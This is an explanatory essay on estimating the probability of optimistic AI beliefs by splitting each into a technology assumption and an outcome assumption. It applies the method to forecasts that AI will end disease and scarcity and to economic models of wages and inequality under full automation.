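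Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy" and advises against reasoning this way at all. Silver's low starting figure may have been reasonable. His more likely mistake was to think that a candidate strong enough to win four stages would still have no better than an even chance in each of the others. Arbital adds that even people who know they should estimate each stage as if the earlier ones had already happened don't adjust their estimates enough, because imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing one.

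People also tend to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so anyone can make a claim look unlikely by adding stages. A sceptic could say that AI teaching will raise marks only if the AI is good enough, schools can afford it, teachers accept it, parents accept it, governments allow it, pupils pay attention to it and the lessons suit the test. Giving each of these seven conditions a 50 per cent chance and multiplying them produces less than 1 per cent. But if AI were already giving most lessons, schools would be able to afford it and governments would have allowed it, so these two conditions can't count against O a second time.

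In his reply, jefftk accepts that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps as true, and thinks this is a reason to trust such estimates less. But he defends splitting as long as the probabilities are conditional. He points out that businesses estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a sale, by estimating each step, and says this works much better than guessing the total. This only modestly supports splitting beliefs about AI, because a business can measure how many customers complete each step, and nobody can yet do that for a world with far more capable AI.

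Using only two parts avoids much of the problem. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.9. Someone who splits it into ten steps has to give each about 0.99 to reach 0.9, and if she never goes above 0.9 for any step, she ends up with at most 0.35. With two parts, the same cap gives at most 0.81. She should still be willing to write 0.95 or 0.99 when the evidence supports it. If the sceptic's seven conditions seem important, she can use them as reminders when she estimates T and O, without multiplying their probabilities.

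It also helps to estimate the whole belief directly and compare the result with the product. If the parent's direct estimate is 0.5 and her product is 0.2, one of them is wrong, and she should find out which. The forecaster Nuño Sempere discusses the same choice for predictions of catastrophe in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. A low product may mean that the method is biased, or that several things really must happen, and he would give some probability to each explanation. His opponents use the first explanation, the multiple-stage objection, to defend high estimates of doom. An optimist who uses it to defend her own belief should accept it from them too.

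Sempere also suggests allowing for the chance that the question is framed badly. The multiplication rule is always correct, but "lessons" may be a poor way to describe how children learn in 2035. If the parent is 80 per cent confident in her framing, and gives her belief a probability of 0.2 if the framing is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, her overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24.

The objection about alternative routes applies mainly to the outcome. Marks could rise without AI, because of smaller classes or better-paid teachers, and the 0.54 in the table includes this possibility. The probability of 0.2 therefore counts against the parent's belief about AI, but not against her hope that children will learn more. If T holds, AI could also raise marks in more than one way, by explaining things well or by freeing teachers to help the weakest pupils, and her estimate of O given T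 should cover both.

In the post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum user called TFD points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes to an outcome makes the total far too high. If five routes each have a 5 per cent chance and no two can happen together, the total is 25 per cent, but someone who gives each 10 per cent gets 50 per cent. Adding the probabilities of routes that can happen together also counts some futures twice.

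The same method works for the beliefs about disease, work and control, but those estimates are even less certain than the ones for schools, so a range usually reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. If the parent thinks P(T) is between 0.2 and 0.6, and P(O given T) is between 0.3 and 0.7, the product is between 0.06 and 0.42, so her belief is more likely to be false than true even with the highest values.

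## How to test the belief that AI will soon end disease and scarcity

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes the most detailed case for this belief in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicts that "powerful AI" would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks the results could include treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, a fall of 95 per cent or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

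He presents this as what might happen "if everything goes right", and the five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives. He also lists five limits on what intelligence can do. Experiments on cells, animals and people can only run so fast. Some questions can't be answered without data that nobody has. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Human laws and habits are slow to change, and even powerful AI can't break the laws of physics. Because of these limits, he is very sceptical that it could deliver a century of progress in one year.

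Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, writes more about scarcity. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with good governance people could then "theoretically" have anything else. He says developers should first solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman is trying to persuade readers everything will be fine, when by default it won't be.

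Amodei has since restated his forecast with fewer qualifications. Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* reports that he told investors in a November 2026 video, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He kept one condition, "if we do this right". His deadline has hardly moved since his 2024 essay, in which the fastest timeline ended between 2031 and 2036. But in the essay he allowed that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, and he predicted only better treatment for heart disease.

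Hassabis has become more confident about AI itself. Earlier in 2026 he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI with the full cognitive range of the human brain, in three to five years. By October he expected it within two to three, according to Mint's profile *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he saw "hard things, but not impossible things" when he spoke of curing cancer, which is a much weaker claim than a cure within ten years.

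Amodei's four diseases make the belief testable. The technology assumption (T) could be that by the end of 2036 regulators will have approved new treatments that can prevent or cure most cases of cancer, heart disease, Alzheimer's and mental illness. The outcome assumption (O) could be that by the end of 2041 most people in the world who need these treatments will be getting them, and that the same advances in biology won't have caused harm on a similar scale. O needs the later date because a drug approved in December 2036 can't help many people that year. Scarcity needs a separate test, which follows.

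### Can AI do the research?

Forecasters have often underestimated what AI would be able to do. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent results on standard tests of AI suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

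Scores have risen even faster on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best system solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Epoch corrected the set between the two tests, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections could explain only part of the rise. Anyone who dismissed Amodei's "powerful AI" in 2024 because AI systems were then bad at research mathematics should now think it more likely.

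Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer or another mathematician can check an answer without waiting for a physical experiment. A biologist with a brilliant idea about Alzheimer's still has to test it on cells, then on animals, then on people. So the scores are good evidence that AI could propose excellent experiments, but much weaker evidence about how soon those experiments would produce cures.

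Amodei argues that biology lacks intelligence more than anything else. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. He also thinks scientists could have made many of them much earlier. For example, they had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in other organisms. He concludes that hundreds of such discoveries could be made by connecting existing facts, and that AI could make them at ten times the present rate or more.

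This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but the factor of ten is a guess, as Amodei himself says. CRISPR looks like an obvious missed opportunity because people now know it works. In the 1980s it was one of thousands of odd facts about bacteria, and most of the others have led to nothing comparable. A very intelligent AI would probably choose better among such facts than people do, but it would still have to test many that led nowhere.

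His forecast for cancer also goes further than the trend he bases it on. He notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for the last few decades. Compounded, that decline would reduce the rate by 64 per cent over 50 years and 87 per cent over 100, and a fall of 95 per cent would take almost 150 years. Compressing a century of ordinary progress into a decade would therefore defeat most cancer, as he says. But his figure of 95 per cent also requires AI to find something better than that century would have brought, such as the drugs he hopes for that destroy tumours at a very early stage.

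### Faster work and finished products

Altman says scientists have told him that AI has made them two or three times more productive. People can badly misjudge how AI affects their productivity. In 2025 METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

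That result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in 2026 that AI now seemed to save time. METR could not reliably estimate how much, partly because many developers were no longer willing to do certain tasks without AI, and AI probably helped most on those tasks. The earlier trial still shows that people's feeling of having worked faster is poor evidence that they did, even when they are skilled and have just finished the work.

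A gain at one stage of the work can lead to a smaller gain in the finished product. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what the software should do, review the code, fix what breaks and persuade people to use it, and AI may not have made those jobs much faster. Or perhaps programmers used AI to write less important code. In either case, counting lines of code would greatly exaggerate the benefit to users.

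Medicines take longer to get from research to product than software does, as Hassabis's company Isomorphic Labs illustrates. In 2025 he said that it would be testing AI-designed drugs on people in clinical trials by the end of that year. CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reports that in January he moved the date to the end of 2026. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion and had "positive preclinical results" for cancer and immune diseases, but it was still preparing for its first trials. WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026) reports that the company had still not tested a drug on people a week later, when the drug company Merck began working with it. Over the same year, Hassabis moved his forecast for AGI closer.

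A delay of a year is common in drug development and doesn't show that the drugs are bad. Other companies have got further. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published results from a mid-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company had used AI to choose the drug's biological target and design the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out slightly less. This is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients, divided among four groups, and was too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

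AI can already help design drugs that are worth testing on people. Fortune reports that Hassabis believes moving research from the laboratory to computer simulation could make it 1,000 times more efficient. Nobody has yet shown that AI-designed drugs pass large trials much more often than other drugs, and T depends heavily on whether they do.

### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Suppose a drug takes four years of research and six years of trials. If AI makes the research 100 times faster, it takes about two weeks. The trials still take six years, so the total falls from 10 years to just over six. Making the research another 100 times faster would save only about two more weeks, while making the trials twice as fast would save three years.

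| | Research (years) | Trials (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No help from AI** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Research 100 times faster** | 0.04 | 6 | 6.04 |
| **Research 100 times faster, trials twice as fast** | 0.04 | 3 | 3.04 |
| **Research 100 times faster, trials take one year** | 0.04 | 1 | 1.04 |

In general, if AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor of *k* and leaves the rest alone, then

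$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/k}$$

With *s* = 0.4 and *k* = 100, the whole process is only 1.66 times as fast. Even if the research took no time, the speed-up would be 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. The same formula fits the software figures if writing code was about 36 per cent of the work behind a release, because making that part 2.8 times as fast would then raise the number of releases by 30 per cent. Ordinary bottlenecks could therefore have caused the gap, though this doesn't prove that they did.

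The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. In his "weak links" model, production depends on many tasks, and doing much more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. A factory with unlimited steel and no electricity produces nothing. In the strictest case, every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. If AI did a fifth of the work for free, and the people who used to do it moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise by a quarter (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Jones allows for some substitution between tasks, which makes the gain larger but still limited. The limit rises steeply as AI takes over more of the work. Even in the strictest case, output would be ten times as high if AI did 90 per cent of the work, and a hundred times as high at 99 per cent. The model therefore gives a reason to expect the largest gains late, after AI has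 also learned to do the slowest and most awkward tasks.

Amodei replies that AI could shorten the trials too. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and only a huge study can distinguish such a small benefit from chance. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the size of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says regulators approved in nine months. He thinks very effective drugs could take about a year from start to finish, and that companies could test many of them at once.

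This is a strong reply for some diseases. But COVID-19 was spreading fast, so researchers could count enough infections within months to see that the vaccines worked. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's would have to be tested on healthy people, some of whom would develop the disease many years later. A trial of a better drug would need fewer volunteers, but researchers would still have to wait for the untreated ones to fall ill. To finish sooner, they would need an early sign in the blood or brain that reliably predicts who will get Alzheimer's, and regulators would have to accept it. AI might find such a sign, though checking that it predicts the disease could also take years. Amodei similarly thinks that reliable biological markers are probably what researchers on ageing need most.

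Failed trials also add delay. If a drug fails at the end of a six-year trial, and researchers need the results to design a better one for another six-year trial, the second drug arrives after about 12 years, even if the research is almost instant. Testing many drugs in parallel helps only if some of the first ones work. But AI might also make failure rarer. If one drug in ten passes its trials, a company has to test ten on average to get one that works, and raising the rate to one in two would reduce that to two.

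If trials still take six years, most of the treatments that T requires must be in trials by the end of 2030. If Amodei is right that trials can take one year, the deadline is the end of 2035. So a reader in 2030 who finds few promising Alzheimer's drugs in trials, and no sign that trials are finishing faster, should give T a very low probability, however well AI does at mathematics.

### Would cheap intelligence end scarcity?

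Bottlenecks matter even more for scarcity. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of the electricity that runs it. That would make advice, software and design very cheap, but people also want houses, food and transport. He suggests that robots could provide these, because once people have made the first million humanoid robots in the old way, those robots could mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots. If they could run the whole supply chain, most of the bottlenecks in production would disappear.

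His essay describes this process without estimating how long it would take. He thought robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027, but a robot that can do some tasks is far from being able to build and run a mine. He also doesn't explain how energy would become abundant in the 2030s, although cheap intelligence would depend on it. The assumption about technology is therefore less well supported for scarcity than for disease, where Amodei at least explains what would cause the acceleration.

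Some things, such as land, would stay scarce even if robots could make everything else. If a household spends a quarter of its income on the land under its home and everything else becomes free, it could have at most four times as much as before, assuming it wanted more of everything in the same proportions. It would probably get less, because other households would also have money to spare and would bid up the price of land in the most popular places. Being four times better off would still be wonderful for most people, and a hopeful person might reasonably mean no more than this by "abundance".

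Amodei's figures for poor countries also fall well short of an end to scarcity. He puts output per person at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In what he calls a "dream scenario", poor countries would grow by 20 per cent a year after powerful AI arrives. Ten years of this would raise $2,000 to about $12,400, a sixth of the present American figure. He stresses that this won't happen by default, and he is less confident about growth than about medicine. (Averages also don't show who within a country would receive the income, which depends on what happens to work.)

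### Would the cures reach people?

A cure can exist for decades without ending a disease. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis with drugs since the mid-twentieth century. ABC Color's *Las muertes por tuberculosis bajan un 4 %* (2026) reports that, according to the World Health Organization (WHO), about half of people who develop the disease die without treatment, while the recommended drugs can cure 90 per cent. Yet the WHO's latest annual report, published in November 2026, estimates that tuberculosis killed 1.13 million people in 2025.

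Of the 10.6 million people who fell ill with tuberculosis in 2025, 2.2 million were missing from the official figures because nobody diagnosed them or reported their cases, according to Tribune Online's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026). Only 59 per cent of newly diagnosed patients had a rapid test that the WHO recommends. For half of all patients, treatment costs more than a fifth of their household's annual income. About 370,000 people had a form that resists rifampicin, one of the main drugs, and only 42 per cent of them received treatment for it.

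If the test is whether most people who need a treatment get it, ordinary tuberculosis probably passes, since health services diagnosed and reported 79 per cent of cases, but the drug-resistant form fails. Neither is close to the "end of disease", because more than a million people can still die every year even when a cure reaches most patients.

Progress has also been slow. UA.News' *Global tuberculosis incidence fell by 1.6% in 2025* gives WHO estimates of 1.74 million tuberculosis deaths in 2015, 1.18 million in 2024 and 1.13 million in 2025. (The previous year's WHO report, summarised in the agency's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges* (2025), gave over 1.2 million for 2024, so it is safer to compare figures from the same edition.) Deaths have fallen by 35 per cent since 2015, or about 4 per cent a year. The international target is a 90 per cent fall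 by 2030. At the present rate, the world would reach it in the late 2060s.

Some of the WHO's figures also support optimism. Tuberculosis deaths halved in Africa and in Europe between 2015 and 2025, and the WHO estimates that treatment has saved 86 million lives since 2000, as allAfrica's *Tuberculose* (2026) also reports. Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record of reaching people once it exists. He points out that governments and health agencies eradicated smallpox in the 1970s and have nearly eradicated polio and guinea worm. Tuberculosis is a harder case, because it mostly affects poor people and patients must take the drugs for months.

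If T were true, some of these obstacles would probably shrink, and in that respect O would be more likely. Amodei expects powerful AI to produce treatments that are easier to distribute, such as a malaria vaccine that people need only once, and to plan their distribution better. A single injection against tuberculosis would spare patients months of pills, and far fewer would drop out of treatment.

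Ending scarcity might not make anyone pay to fight tuberculosis. Poor and middle-income countries had $6.6 billion for the disease in 2025, and the target for 2027 is $22 billion a year. The gap of about $15 billion is roughly three times what investors gave Isomorphic Labs in a single round. Rich countries could afford to close it now, but international donors cut their contributions by 14 per cent in 2025, from $1.1 billion to $940 million. Growth would make it easier for donors to give, and the countries with the most tuberculosis might become rich enough to fund their own programmes, as some are beginning to do. But scarcity doesn't explain the 2025 cut, because donors could easily have afforded to keep paying.

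Amodei thinks that perhaps half of the health benefits of powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, but he says this would take a huge effort. He also worries that some people will refuse treatments that work, as some now refuse vaccines. So even his detailed, optimistic forecast does not predict that disease will end everywhere within a decade.

The other half of O, that the same advances won't cause comparable harm, becomes less likely if T is true because, as Nielsen argues, knowledge that leads to cures can also lead to weapons. Amodei calls the risks the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future, but his essay sets them aside to describe that future. A reader who takes his forecast as the probability of the whole belief ignores the chance that something goes badly wrong.

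These estimates are matters of judgement. Someone who expects trials to stay slow might give T a probability of 0.05, while someone who accepts Amodei's argument about trials might give it 0.4. For O given T, a range of 0.4 to 0.7 would allow for treatments that are easier to deliver, donors who still don't pay and the risk of misuse. Multiplying the two gives the whole belief a probability between 0.02 and 0.28. Most of that range comes from T, so trial results for AI-designed drugs should change the estimate more than another record score in mathematics.

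## How to test the belief that AI will do all the work and everyone will prosper

People who expect AI to do all the work and everyone to prosper disagree about where people's income would come from. Some think people will keep well-paid jobs even when machines can do every task better. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, calls this possible and "perhaps even likely". Others think people won't need wages. Elon Musk expects work to become optional and calls the result "universal high income".

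Both versions need the same assumption about technology (T). One testable form of it is that by the end of 2045, AI systems and robots will be able to do every paid task as well as people and more cheaply. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2042 or by 2098, depending on how the question was worded, so someone could reasonably give T a probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5.

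For the jobs version, the outcome assumption (O) could be that in 2050 most adults who want a job have one that pays at least today's median wage, adjusted for inflation. For the optional-work version, O could be that nine in ten people worldwide live better without working than the median person in their country lives now. Both versions also assume that people still control the machines, which is a separate question.

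### Why people might keep their jobs

Smith's argument rests on *comparative advantage*. A worker or machine has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by spending time on it. He imagines that some amount of computing power can do either an hour of medical work, worth $1,000, or an hour of electrical engineering, worth $2,000. A human doctor's hour of medical work is worth $200. To complete the example, suppose the doctor could also do $50 worth of engineering in an hour.

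| | Medical work | Engineering | Engineering given up per dollar of medical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2.00 |
| **Human doctor** | $200 | $50 | $0.25 |

The AI is better at both jobs. But together they produce $1,050 if the AI sees the patient and she does the engineering, and $2,200 if they swap. So it pays to employ her as a doctor even though the AI is five times better at it.

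Smith thinks limits on computing power could keep the world in this position. However fast chipmakers work, computing power will be limited at any given time, and people don't need any of it to do their jobs. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* also argues that people are limited by time and AI by computing power, which leaves room for both. A society that AI has made very rich could also pay people more for the work left to them, and Smith imagines $300 haircuts and $2,000 doctor's appointments. Some readers objected that computing power will become almost free. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI, so using it for minor tasks will always mean giving up something valuable.

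Smith doesn't claim that this is certain. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed city land and human care, and after the car arrived people had more profitable uses for both. People and AI both need energy, and if AI's owners bid up the price far enough, other people might not be able to afford fuel or even food. Smith thinks chips will probably stay scarce because the cost of building a chip factory has doubled about every four years. But when he republished the essay in 2026, he added that it supports legal limits on the land and energy that data centres can use. So his optimism also depends on chips staying scarce or on governments imposing such limits.

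### Why wages could still fall

Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides gain from trading, but not that people earn a good wage. Suppose chipmakers produce so much computing power that the best engineering projects run out, and some of the AI starts seeing patients. If an hour with the AI is worth five times as much as an hour with a human doctor, she can't charge more than a fifth of its price. When the computing power for an hour's appointment costs $500, she can earn up to $100. If it costs $5, she can earn at most $1, even though she still has a comparative advantage in medicine and may still have a job.

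The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, shows that this holds for a whole economy. Once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, a person's wage settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to do the same work:

$$\text{wage} \le \text{computing power needed} \times \text{value of a unit of computing power}$$

His result partly supports Smith. The value of a unit of computing power falls at first but levels off above zero, because by then doubling the amount of computing power roughly doubles output. So wages don't fall to zero. But Smith expects the value to keep rising, and it doesn't, so wages stop growing while the economy continues to grow. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

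Restrepo still concludes that total wages would be higher than before AI. In a competitive economy that already uses everyone efficiently, total output can't rise if a small group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces what they did before AI. The workers must therefore have been adding at least as much to output outside the zone. Since competition pays them what they add, their average wage outside the zone must be at least as high as it was before AI.

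This argument is clever but limited. It concerns the total, so some workers could still lose a great deal, and Restrepo expects sudden losses for workers when AI learns to do their last remaining task. It also assumes that skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the zone needs land or energy, it has to compete for them with the AI economy outside, though Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of both.

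Matthew Barnett is less hopeful about scarce resources in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He uses a standard formula for an economy's output,

$$Y = A \, L^{a} K^{b} W^{c}, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If AI can replace any worker, running more AI has the same effect as adding workers.

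Suitable hypothetical values are *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1. If AI makes the workforce ten times as large and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 60 per cent. If there are also ten times as many machines and buildings, it falls by only 21 per cent, because only land is now in short supply. A 26 per cent improvement in technology would cancel that fall. Barnett therefore thinks wages could well rise for many years after full automation.

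But Barnett doesn't think technology can improve forever. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, extra AI workers push wages down towards the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett puts the chance of wages below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He doesn't assume full automation in these estimates, so his figures given T would presumably be higher. Wages could also stay above subsistence but fall well below today's median, which would fail the test for O.

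### Whether any tasks remain

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines keep moving on to harder ones. As in Jones's "weak links" model, people whose work machines take over move to the tasks that remain. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages can rise forever, because people become scarce relative to machines. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, machines eventually reach it, and a worker then earns no more than a machine that does the same job.

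In Korinek and Suh's simulations, output grew by about 2 per cent a year and wages kept pace when machines took over a constant 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. When full automation took 20 years, wages rose slightly and then collapsed before the end. When it took five years, wages collapsed after about three, and then stayed flat while output grew by 18 per cent a year. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages after the collapse were a little over a third of their starting level. In another simulation, AI automated many tasks quickly but left a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapsed there too, but began to recover after about nine years.

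Restrepo's zone without AI wouldn't rescue these workers, because they need machines as well as skill, and full automation makes machines far more valuable elsewhere. Renting the machines they used at the start would then cost more than everything they produced with them.

The assumption that AI will do *all* the work leads to the case in which wages collapse. Someone who expects high wages to last because people will always be better at something doubts that assumption. The jobs version is therefore close to unrealistic on its own terms, though it could still come true in several ways. If AI also speeds up research, better technology can raise wages again, both in Korinek and Suh's model and according to the formula in Restrepo's. A society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Or it could slow automation down, which keeps wages growing in the simulation but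 eventually gives up almost all the output that full automation would have brought.

| | Assumption that matters most | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Computing power stays scarce, and AI doesn't take the energy people need | They can stay high and rise |
| Restrepo | Only skill and computing power are scarce | The total ends up higher than before AI, then stops growing |
| Epoch AI | Land and energy are scarce, and technology eventually stops improving | They may rise for years, then probably fall below subsistence |
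| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Machines can do every task, and technology doesn't otherwise improve | They rise slightly, then collapse |

None of these models is based on data from a fully automated economy, and each leaves out factors that another includes. A range of 0.1 to 0.4 for the probability of O given T would allow for faster research and protected jobs. If the probability of T is between 0.2 and 0.5, the jobs version has a probability between 0.02 and 0.2.

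### Who would own the machines

Someone can believe the optional-work version and still accept that wages will collapse. Barnett himself defends this version in *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), which he wrote with two co-founders of Mechanize, a company that works towards automating all jobs. They argue that people could live on investments, rents and government payments instead of wages. They calculate that if the American economy and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could pay everyone aged 18 or over more than $150,000 a year.

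Barnett and colleagues model this future on Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. Qatar shows that a state can be generous to citizens whose work it hardly needs, but it excludes migrants from most of these benefits. A country that owns a great deal of AI might treat its own citizens equally well and give little to anyone else. Barnett and colleagues claim only that citizens of rich democracies face a small risk of destitution, which is much narrower than the claim that everyone will prosper.

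In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel examine who would receive the income if governments did nothing. They explain that inequality from investment has tended to correct itself until now. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich buy more hammers, each hammer earns less and workers become more valuable. Robots that can use the hammers would end this correction. Owners could keep adding machines without needing more workers, and the people who saved most and earned the best returns would keep pulling further ahead. If two equal fortunes grew by 20 and 15 per cent a year, the first would be more than eight times the size of the second after 50 years.

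Income and wealth are already very unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to rise even further than 0.75, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would contribute little to an automated economy. The Gini coefficient for shares in public companies is over 0.9, and 42 per cent of Americans own no shares.

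Inequality doesn't rule out prosperity. If investments grew by 18 per cent a year, the rate at which output grows in Korinek and Suh's simulation, $1,000 would become about $143,000 in 30 years. Someone with modest savings could do very well while falling far behind a billionaire. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so they would depend entirely on other people or the state.

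Poor countries would be in a similar position. They have been catching up with rich countries by importing equipment and making their plentiful labour more productive, and full automation would remove the advantage of having that labour. Their natural resources could make up for only a small part of this loss, because about 5 per cent of the world's income now goes to the owners of natural resources, and many of those owners are foreign.

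### Whether the owners would share

Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier in one respect. Governments now hesitate to tax the rich heavily because they want people to work hard and start businesses. If machines did all the work, that reason would disappear, and voters might also see inherited machines as less deserved than a salary.

Collecting the tax would probably become harder, though, because higher returns would let owners shift their capital abroad faster. Suppose an investor has the same amount in two countries, and when one raises its taxes, she puts all her new investment in the other. If she earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the other after about a decade, but if she earns 100 per cent, this will take a year at most. A country that attracted enough capital this way could outgrow the rest of the world, and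 other countries would then struggle to make it co-operate. Trammell and Patel conclude that establishing a lasting global tax on capital may one day be the most important problem in the world, and they are not confident that anyone will solve it.

The people in power might not want to share at all. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares an automated economy to a state that lives on oil revenue. Such a state doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes, so it has less reason to invest in their education and health. Ordinary people there often end up worse off than in countries with more varied economies. The paper predicts the same incentives, with much higher stakes, for governments and companies that earn their money from AI.

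Norway is an obvious counterexample because it has a great deal of oil and treats its citizens very well, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Its history suggests that strong institutions can resist the incentive if they exist beforehand, which is less reassuring for people in countries without them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from governments to the whole of society: people could slowly lose their influence without any AI seizing power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create, and that they depend less on people as AI takes over these roles. The losses can also reinforce one another. For example, a company that makes its money from AI could spend some of it lobbying for laws that favour AI over human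 workers.

Barnett and colleagues reply that democracies already redistribute a great deal, although many rich people would prefer that they didn't. In developed countries, public social spending has risen from less than 10 per cent of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent now. Much of it goes to old or disabled people, whom the economy doesn't need as workers. If the rich controlled politics, they would presumably have abolished progressive taxes long ago.

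This is good evidence that democracies also support people who don't work. But it all comes from a century in which governments needed most adults as workers, taxpayers and sometimes soldiers. T would remove that need, so projecting the trend forward without adjustment repeats the mistake of estimating O for today's world.

Trammell and Patel accept that democracy might not survive by default, but they think people could preserve it deliberately. When machines took over physical work, people who wanted to stay fit started going to the gym. In the same way, a society could design laws and institutions that give ordinary people power after their labour has lost its value. Trammell and Patel don't describe these institutions in any detail. They add that power can also come from the ability to do damage, which AI may spread more widely. But a world where many people can threaten disaster would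 be dangerous for everyone.

Someone who trusts democratic politics might give O a probability of 0.6 if T is true, and someone persuaded by Drago and Laine might give it 0.2. The optional-work version then has a probability between 0.04 and 0.3. The probability would be higher if the claim covered only citizens of rich democracies, because they could prosper without a global tax or help from abroad. Either version would be enough for widespread prosperity. The chance that at least one comes true is higher than the chance of either alone, but lower than the sum of the two.

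### What employment figures show so far

AI doesn't do all the work in any country, so today's employment figures can only show the effects of much weaker AI. In an August update of their "Canaries" study, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement of workers. But in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment among people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent below that of their peers. That gap is not an unemployment rate, since some young people may have found other kinds of work.

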